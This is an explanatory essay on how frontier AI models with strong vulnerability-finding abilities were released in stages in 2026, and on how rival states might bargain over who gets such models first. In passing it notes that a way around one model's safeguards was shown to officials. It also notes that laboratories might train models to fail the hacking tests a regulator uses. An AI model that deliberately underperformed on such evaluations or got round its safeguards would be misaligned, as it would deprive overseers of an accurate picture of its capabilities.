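States that receive a model at the same moment can still benefit from it at different speeds, mainly because some have more computing power. Suppose state A can run a million copies at once, B 250,000 and C 20,000, and each first wants to check all the software it depends on for flaws. If the check would take a single copy two million days, A finishes in two days, B in eight and C in a hundred. For more than three months, A would know about flaws in software that C was still using and had not yet checked. C could rent more capacity, but probably only from A or B. To finish on the same day as A, C would have to start 98 days earlier, which A would consider a head start.

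## Staged access in practice in 2026

Giving C the shared model 98 days before A would be staged access. American AI companies released their strongest models this way in 2026. Initially, the companies decided who got access first. From June the American government took a growing part in the decision, and allied governments complained that they had to wait. The United States and its allies trust each other far more than A, B and C do, so real rivals would probably find staged access even harder.

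The first stage was Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in early April. The model was so good at finding flaws in software that the company considered it too risky to release widely. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries would join once they met the company's security requirements. They included power, water and healthcare companies as well as makers of widely used software. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

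The public got a more limited version, Fable 5, in early June. It passes certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 but without some of these safeguards, and Anthropic reserved it for a limited group that included its Glasswing partners.

### Why defenders might go first

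A model that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic argues against giving such a model to everyone on the same day, even though that may look even-handed, mainly because attackers can use a flaw soon after the model finds it, while coordinated disclosure takes much longer. By convention, researchers wait 90 days before they publish a flaw, or about 45 days after the fix if the maker finishes one sooner. With a simultaneous release, attackers could spend those weeks breaking into unrepaired systems. If defenders get the model first, they can do some of the disclosure and repair before attackers have it.

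The argument depends on attackers soon having something similar. Otherwise, Anthropic could protect everyone by keeping the model to itself. In June the company expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those developers could release them without safeguards.

A defender's head start can also benefit people who don't have one. If Mozilla uses Mythos to fix flaws in Firefox, users in every country get the fixes. But outsiders benefit only if the defenders check software that outsiders use and report what they find. An American bank, for example, has little reason to look for flaws in a Polish water utility's software.

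Spies can use the same ability. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that American agencies, including the NSA, have tested Mythos for digital espionage as well as for defence. Letting a government go first is not quite the same as letting defenders go first, because an intelligence agency may prefer to leave open some flaws that a software maker would want to repair.

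### What early access yielded

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, has the best figures. In about a month, the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox.

A large number of flaws doesn't prove much about the model, because the partners might have found many of them with models that anyone could use. The Firefox figure is the most informative because it can be compared with an earlier result. Mozilla had found less than a tenth as many flaws in version 148 using Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Its staff may have searched harder the second time, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

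Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers. It published its progress.

| Stage reached by 22 May | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security researchers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

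(The 530 include about 175 that researchers had not checked, because some maintainers asked for reports straight away.)

So maintainers had repaired about 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Anthropic expected the share to rise, since most of the 90-day periods had only just begun, and it thought it had missed some unannounced repairs. But it also described maintainers as overloaded. Some asked it to report flaws more slowly, and an average serious flaw took two weeks to patch. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, but its figures are more believable because they include an unflattering repair rate.

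The delay between finding flaws and fixing them creates a danger. On 22 May, maintainers had up to 455 serious flaws left to patch, and Anthropic had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. Only a small circle was supposed to know about these nearly 1,300 flaws. They were already in the software, but the staged release produced a list of them, and anyone who stole it would have had a head start over the defenders.

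Models already on general sale did much of the repairing. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code, though many were presumably less serious. They were quicker than the open-source projects mainly because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. This suggests that a head start most helps defenders who have enough staff to use it, and that paying more people to write patches might help as much as inviting more organisations to search. Anthropic has since said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

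### An executive order with a voluntary queue

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the same day that Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process in which the government gets access first. The director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

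All of this was to be voluntary. The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework with developers and stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised a mandatory licence to release a model.

Thirty days is a short time for repairs, a third of the usual period for dealing with a single flaw. Software makers would also have no access then, so they would depend on agencies to tell them what the agencies found. The order created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. It also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which have few security staff, get suitable tools. But it did not require every flaw to be reported to the maker, define a trusted partner or mention allied governments.

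### The June shutdown

Ten days later, the government used a different power, export controls. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by foreign nationals. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The directive covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

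Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, saying that it could not reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals alone, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). Suppose a bank in Texas has one account for 2,000 programmers, some of whom are French or Indian. Anthropic can see that a question came from the bank, but not which programmer typed it. The question may even have come from software, since many companies have built programs that query a model automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, warns that the restriction could also reach this kind of indirect use. The firm knew of no earlier case in which the United States had placed export controls on a particular frontier model.

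A measure against foreigners therefore cut off every American customer too. In the three-state case, A would have the same problem if it wanted to exclude only C, because C's citizens may work for companies in A and B.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter did not explain the concern in detail. The company understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. Anthropic admitted that no developer could make such safeguards perfect, and argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would stop practically all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

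The administration worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might misuse the models, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). This is a reasonable worry about Mythos 5, and a small hole in Fable 5's safeguards could be the first of many. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether it had found something more serious than Anthropic knew. But if the flaws were as minor as Anthropic said, shutting down the model did little to hinder a foreign spy, who could have used a different one.

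The government reopened access in stages. On 26 June it allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5. Albergotti and Smith (2026) first reported this in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Glasswing earlier that month, so many of them, including those based abroad, still had to wait. Fable 5 came back for everyone on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the shutdown.

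According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the conditions required Anthropic to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic also promised to let federal agencies test future frontier models before release, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations, and ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reports that Anthropic was working with the government to widen the group.

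### Who approved the partners

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that, before the Anthropic dispute was over, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. A person familiar with the talks said that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that the government now treated all models that capable this way. OpenAI agreed on 26 June, the day the government partly released Mythos 5. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not how the company wanted to release models in the long term, and hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

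In July the government's role seems to have grown again. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relays a CNBC report that the government now had to explicitly approve the companies' lists of partners for both Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter. The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, the kind of clearinghouse the executive order had called for, and one of the sources said Gold Eagle would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models.

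A White House official denied this, saying that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. Both accounts may be narrowly accurate. The order gave the government no power to refuse a release, and no public rule appears to have added one. However, the order says only that its own section does not create a licence, and it doesn't prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls, as the department had done in June.

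After that, a company would have to think hard before turning down a request. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, presumably before the directive made this compulsory. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not welcome the risk of the government turning off its main product again. So a system can be voluntary in law while the companies in it feel they have no choice. It is uncertain how far this was true from July onwards, because the evidence comes mostly from unnamed sources.

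### Rules that nobody could read

The administration finished its framework for reviewing models in early August, but told a handful of technology firms at a meeting that the framework would not be published. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that companies outside the meeting might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called it a "de facto licensing regime". By mid-October the framework was still secret, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models it covered and who was allowed to read it.

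Companies had the same trouble with the list of partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* found widespread confusion about the programme, and described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after in corporate America.

There is a case for some secrecy because laboratories might game the benchmarks a regulator relies on, as Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, told Axios. A company that knew which hacking tasks made a model "covered" could train the model to fail them. That is a good reason to classify the tests, as the order did, but a much weaker reason to hide who can apply, how long a review lasts and how a rejected company can appeal. A hospital that doesn't know why it was excluded can't address the officials' objections.

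Secret rules would be even worse for B and C, since they could not tell whether A had put them last because of a real security problem or because A wanted a longer head start.

### The allies wait

European governments had no part in these decisions. By early July, EU institutions were openly demanding access to Mythos, while only a few countries, including Britain, had received it early enough to run their own tests. Some European lawmakers called America's power to shut off the models a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. Before the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, said that allies could use every capability that adversaries could, provided they moved first. Most allies needed American permission to do so.

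Britain soon found that early access could lapse. Its AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks, and had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. In September, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute and gave it only to a group of American organisations. On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI launched three more models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share these three models with the institute until American authorities had tested them.

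Defending the request, a senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the purpose was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official's account is hard to reconcile with the British tests of Fable 5 a few months earlier, unless American reviewers had finished their own tests first. Most reports described the White House's move as a request, though The Guardian later called it a ban. Anthropic appeared to have complied.

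The request was prudent for the United States, but Britain, which runs much of the same software, could not use the new models to look for flaws in it during the American review. The institute also could not do its job of judging how dangerous the models were. The United States, in turn, lost the chance for a second group of experienced testers to find problems that its own reviewers had missed.

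The White House dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). This removed an obstacle but gave Britain no right of access, since the institute's tests had always depended on the companies' consent. On 13 October, Conner still considered it an open question whether the secret framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

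By November, more allies had access. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that it was supplying its cybersecurity models to NATO's core institutions through the alliance's communications agency. NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. Zorz (2026) reports in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* that Ukraine's digital ministry and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland also had access.

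The token count measures how much NATO used the models, not what it gained, so the European agencies' results are more useful. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions run, and all four now have fixes. ENISA and the team that protects the EU's own networks also checked 27 software projects with several companies' models. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no separate figure for its own models.

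Poland's national computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. MikroTik released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that these stopped the attacks it had seen. Attackers had evidently found at least some weaknesses before defenders fixed them. Such cases support the Europeans' complaint, because American defenders might not have found these flaws for them. They also suggest that wider access works, although six flaws in this case and four in another are a small sample.

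All these agencies still depend on OpenAI to answer their queries, and OpenAI has to obey American law. Dylan Browne, who runs NATO's communications agency, said the agency would use what it learned about costs and usage to evaluate competing products. That could make NATO less dependent on one company, but it would make NATO less dependent on the American government only if some of the competitors were outside the United States.

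### Rivals outside the queue

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, was the most prominent American critic of the restrictions. After the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, Sacks wrote that Trump had rightly chosen to win the AI race by favouring innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he added, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, argued that laboratories improve quickly because they keep overtaking each other. Some investors disliked the uncertainty more than the restrictions themselves. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but found it hard to build anything when the rules kept changing.

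The administration replied that the United States could protect its security and stay ahead. A Commerce Department spokesman said that the department's two weeks of work with Anthropic had served both aims. The short delays support this claim. Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks, while Epoch AI had estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average. Anthropic could also continue its research in the meantime, except where foreign employees needed the suspended models. Such a delay reduces a company's sales before it slows its technical progress, though a long series of delays could leave the company with less money for research.

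In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model that matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks called this "concerning" and warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. One benchmark is weak evidence that Moonshot had caught up overall, and by then anyone could use Fable 5 again. But Moonshot did not need American approval to release its model, so waiting for approval in Washington could delay only American companies.

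This matters for defenders too, because their head start ends when attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere. How long it lasted is uncertain. Axios reported in late June that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American ones on cybersecurity. If so, the head start that began with Glasswing in April lasted less than three months. If open-weight models were instead four to seven months behind in this area, as the British institute estimated in July, it would end between August and November. Anthropic's own forecast implied December at the earliest.

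Sacks's objection and the defenders' case are both reasons to move through the stages quickly if rivals are close behind, because delay wastes the time that staged access is meant to provide. If the lead is only four months, a 30-day stage for the government alone would use up a quarter of it before software makers could start looking for flaws themselves.

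## Agreements between states on who moves first

American officials could change the order of access in 2026 whenever they chose, because no treaty bound them to it. A, B and C could write the order into a treaty under which, for example, A uses the model first and then gives the others a fixed share of everything it gains. But A would have to keep that promise after the model had made it much stronger than B and C, and both would know this when they signed.

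### Why B may not wait

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided peacefully. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which two states can see a bargain they both prefer to war, but no higher authority will make them keep it.

Suppose for now that C is not involved and that the model will bring benefits worth 100. A offers B half of them in a year's time. B could instead try to stop A by force today. A conflict would destroy a fifth of the benefits, and the winner would take the remaining 80.

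| | A's chance of winning | A's expected gain from conflict | B's expected gain from conflict | Most that A would leave B in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60% | 48 | 32 | 52 |
| In a year | 95% | 76 | 4 | 24 |

Today, both sides would rather split the 100 evenly than fight. In a year, A could expect 76 from a conflict and would refuse any split that gave it less, leaving B with 24 at most. B can work this out before signing an agreement, and it expects 32 from fighting now, so it fights, even though fighting destroys 20 that the two could have shared.

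Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargains like this break down if, from one period to the next, the rising side's expected gain from conflict grows by more than the two sides save by not fighting. In the example it grows by 28, and peace saves only 20. If A's chance of winning rose to 80% instead of 95%, the growth would be 16 and a deal would be possible, as it would be for any rise up to 85%. Because the rule compares one period with the next, speed matters as well as size. If the model strengthened A slowly over twenty years, the two states could keep adjusting their bargain.

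B only has to fear the terms it would have to accept once A was stronger, not an attack. It doesn't have to think that A is greedy or dishonest, and Fearon assumes that the states understand each other's motives perfectly. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to a costly fight, but both know that the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

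An early transfer from A to B would help. If A gave B something worth 10 today and could not take it back, B could get up to 34 by waiting, and A would still keep 66, far more than it expects from fighting. Fearon adds that a rising state may want to hand over some of the sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked. For A, that could mean giving B chips or a copy of the model's weights before the model changed the balance of power.

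Such gifts are also dangerous because they strengthen the recipient in the next round of bargaining. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, and Fearon thinks a main reason was that the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more. The refusal may have contributed to a war that both countries wanted to avoid. A could refuse to hand over the weights for the same reason.

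The theory explains why states take risks better than it predicts wars. Fearon thought that fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to gamble in 1914 but did not cause the war by itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. That conclusion depends on governments expecting a large and sudden shift in power. If B expects A's lead to fade, as some past leads in AI have, B has much less reason to act early.

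### Offers and promises in the nuclear age

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control dangerous atomic work everywhere, from the uranium mine onwards, and inspect every country. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and settle the controls afterwards.

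Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its bomb project while the United States still had its weapons. Gromyko proposed that the Americans destroy their weapons first, without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any. The UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it needed Soviet consent and never took effect.

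The order of steps was not the only problem. Baruch also wanted to remove the Security Council veto over punishing violators, and Stalin, who already had a crash programme to build a bomb, might have refused any version. Still, B and C could make the same complaint as the Soviets, because a treaty that stopped all three states from building new models while A kept its existing one would preserve A's lead.

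Close allies can have the same trouble. British scientists helped show that an atomic bomb was possible and then joined the American project. In 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in private that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both governments decided to end it. Roosevelt died the next spring, American officials could not find their copy of the agreement, and few members of Congress knew it existed. In August 1946 President Truman signed the McMahon Act, which stopped the sharing of atomic secrets with every foreign country, including Britain.

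Britain had no way to enforce the agreement. It built its own bomb, tested it in October 1952, and regained close cooperation only in 1958, the year after it had tested hydrogen bombs. This is not a pure case of Fearon's problem, since most of Congress did not know the promise existed. B and C can still learn from it that a promise by A's president may not outlast that president, and that a partner that loses access will find it easier to regain if it has something of its own to trade.

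Ronald Reagan's offer to share missile defence comes closest to the promise A would be making. In 1983 Reagan announced a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders feared that a country with a working shield could strike first without worrying about retaliation. At a meeting with Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan offered to share the technology once it existed. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously when the Americans would not even share milking machines.

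Gorbachev wanted the Americans to keep their research on the shield inside the laboratory for ten years, starting immediately. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. Reagan seems to have meant his offer, but he had to leave office in January 1989, long before anyone could expect a working shield, and he could not bind his successors.

Fourteen months after Reykjavik, the same two leaders signed a treaty that abolished a class of medium-range missiles. Each side destroyed its missiles over three years with the other's inspectors present, so neither had to disarm first and then wait for a stronger rival to keep its word. A, B and C could not copy this directly, because inspectors can watch a missile being cut up but cannot confirm that A has deleted its last copy of a file.

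### "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's proposed joint project, "Intelsat for AGI", is one of the most detailed attempts to set out such steps for AI. It is named after the consortium that built a worldwide satellite network from the 1960s. The key to the weights would be split among nine founding members, the United States and eight partners. Other countries, including China, could join later, and companies could invest. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

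| Owner | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23%, sold in stages |

Votes are based on ownership, so the United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of both the votes and the founders. These include releasing the weights, choosing which company builds the model, setting the model's values and deciding when to deploy it. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, just over the two thirds needed.

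The draft treaty attached to the plan weakens this check by leaving out the founders' separate consent. It also gives companies no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% on sale, and only voting shares counted towards the total, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could take every major decision alone.

The other founders would also have the shared kill switches and the half of the project's computers located outside the United States. If the American government seized the data centres on its own soil, it would get only half of the computing power, and its partners could try to turn that half off. But the partners should not count on a switch inside a building that the American government controls.

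Members would get profits in proportion to their investment, a say in decisions and the right to buy the most advanced chips. Countries outside the project could still be "in good standing" if they had not attacked a member or trained very large models without permission. They would receive cheap but restricted query access, some of the profits, trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

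"Very large" means more than 10^27 operations. This limit already looks too loose, because Kaplan has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than a tenth of that. A country could build something close to the frontier without breaking the agreement, but Forethought's proposal lets the project change the limit over time.

Under the plan, the smaller democracies would first form a coalition so that they could bargain with the United States as a group. After the agreement, members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. The project would then pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to gain enough of a lead that it could slow down at dangerous moments. Permanent arrangements would follow within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

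The last step is the most worrying for B and C, because they would give up independent training at the start and might negotiate the permanent terms when their host was strongest. Bostrom (2025) recounts in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that the original Intelsat moved from American dominance towards a larger role for other countries. But satellites never looked likely to make the United States impossible to resist, so it gave up less by sharing control than an AI host would.

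Many readers will doubt that the United States would join. Forethought replies that the United States would keep control of most decisions while its partners shared the cost and supplied talent and chipmaking equipment. If the United States refused, its partners could threaten to withhold that equipment, close their markets or build a rival project. Forethought admits that such threats sound far-fetched today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe they are about to lose all influence. This seems plausible, but the threats would work best before the United States had all the chips it needed, and governments may not be frightened enough to make them until afterwards.

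### Pooling computers or selling shares

A more equal version would give an international body its own computers and staff. People often call this a "CERN for AGI", after the European physics laboratory whose members jointly run the Large Hadron Collider. Members would own the model jointly from the start, so B and C would not have to wait for A to pay them.

Bostrom doubts that an AI project run jointly by several countries could keep a secret. Physicists at CERN publish their results, whereas an AI laboratory with staff from many countries would have to stop them from taking ideas, code or whole models home. The project might also be slower than a company. It would not stop anyone from running a national project alongside it, so the members would need a separate ban on rivals, for which Bostrom sees little political will. But he thinks a joint project could be fairer and more acceptable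 to several great powers. China might conceivably close its own projects for a shared one, but not for an American company.

Under Bostrom's own proposal, companies would go on developing AGI, but people and governments everywhere could buy shares in them, including governments that the host country regards as rivals. This would need no new international body. He suggests a possible cap of 20% for any one country. He points out that a purely American government project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership, while shareholding would at least be open to anyone with money to invest.

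Unlike a promise, shares would give B something it owned from the first day. But B would own them under A's laws. A could seize the shares, tax away the profits, or forbid the company to sell its best models abroad, in which case B might earn dividends from a model it was not allowed to use. Bostrom answers that A's own rich and powerful citizens would also hold shares and would resist any attack on property rights. He would also place some data centres abroad and perhaps give foreign governments a joint power to shut down those in the host country. He accepts that none of this would persuade America's rivals to abandon their own efforts today, but he thinks it should be compared with a closed national project, which would give them even more reason to race.

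### Building a model without the leader

B and C could also stop waiting for A. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. They argue that these countries must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese systems that can be withdrawn, or use less AI and fall behind. Such a withdrawal happened in June 2026, when a letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off two of its models.

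The partners would share computers, researchers and specialised data. Sharing makes most sense for training, because a model costs the same to train however many countries use it, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. The proposal estimates that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computers for it will cost over $20 billion. The partners also have researchers to draw on, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

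The partners' obvious weakness is computing power. By the proposal's count, the United States had the equivalent of about 1.08 million H100 chips in October 2025, and the rest of the G7 had 79,000, about 7% as many. Abecassis and colleagues accept that the partners cannot match American spending soon, but reply that developers such as DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier with much less money, and that the EU has planned five sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027.

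If frontier models take fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as the newer evidence suggests, a coalition can afford to train one. But researchers also need computers for experiments, and the Americans would keep a large advantage there. The coalition would probably produce a good model some months behind the best. That would protect its members from a sudden loss of access, but not from a leader whose progress was compounding. Whichever member hosted the computers would also be in A's position on a smaller scale.

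### Stopping instead of sharing

Under another proposal, nobody would go first. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could lead to human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, while people go on using today's AI.

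The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Forethought's limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The coalition would find the world's AI chips, gather them in monitored sites and track new ones. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would keep checking for themselves, since neither country would rely on the other's word. The coalition would phase in these rules.

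Other countries would have to join or face pressure such as sanctions. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that states would not keep to a voluntary halt in AI development. Armed forces want the abilities that make a model dangerous, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would do the same. Scher and colleagues agree that verification is essential but think it is practical, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make.

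That works well as long as frontier training needs so many chips. But better algorithms reduce the number needed, and inspectors can't count research advances as they can count chips. The agreement would therefore also restrict some research and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. These restrictions would be much harder to check than limits on chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new methods could weaken the agreement and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

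A halt reduces the commitment problem because it keeps A from growing much stronger, so B has less to fear from waiting. But A keeps the lead it already has. C might accept that more readily than B would, since C had little chance of winning a race and a halt would at least stop it from falling further behind.

### Threats in place of promises

States that cannot trust one another's promises may still be deterred by threats. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any state's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence before it succeeds. They reason that every government can foresee this, so none should try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

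In the numerical example, B can use its option of fighting now as a standing warning to A. A can keep using AI in hospitals and offices, but B will fight if A starts on the step that would raise A's chance of winning to 95%. The two states can do this without a treaty if they share an understanding of which projects B will not tolerate.

The warning may work only for a limited time. If A's model also made A much better at protecting itself, B would have to act before that happened, perhaps on weak evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state could not protect a project of this size, because putting the data centres out of reach would take years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could respond during construction. This argument is persuasive about data centres but less so about software, since models are already helping their owners find and repair flaws in it.

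B would also have to know what A was doing. Even with access to Anthropic's internal records, outside experts disagreed about how far AI had sped up the company's research, so a foreign intelligence service could easily misjudge a rival's progress. B might then start a conflict over a harmless project or react too late for its threat to work. To reduce this risk, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreed rules on how each side would respond, inspections that separate ordinary AI services from dangerous projects, and perhaps AI inspectors that report only whether a site complies. They also mention joint off-switches, which would need tamper-resistant hardware that engineers have not yet perfected.

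C gets little from any of this because it cannot threaten A's project. It has to hope that B's threats protect it too, and B might be content with a private deal with A that leaves C out.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last decades. They hope growing wealth will make governments more relaxed, and that the great powers will then develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision and with an agreement on how to divide the benefits. So the threats would delay the problem of making believable promises, but the states would eventually have to solve it.

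### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

No public agreement does what these proposals describe. The most prominent new agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dates from 29 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and "super intelligence" is simply President Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

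*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord on how companies supervise themselves, with voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering making them binding. Officials later met the signers and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

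None of these reported terms gives another company or country access to a model. An external auditor could still help rivals, who now must rely largely on what companies choose to disclose. But an auditor chosen under an American accord would reassure American officials more than Chinese ones, and B would want a say in the choice.

China is not a party to the accord, although Mark Zuckerberg reportedly pitched the idea at a state dinner for its president, Xi Jinping. The two governments had held talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was sensible and fairly easy to make, since neither country had to give up or reveal a capability. It did not cover access to models, and the two countries have since made no public agreement to share a frontier model or to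 set the order in which they may develop one.

Britain hopes to bring in more countries through the G20, which includes both the United States and China. It will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in November 2026 that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. That list does not include shared access, though negotiators could try to add it under beneficial use.

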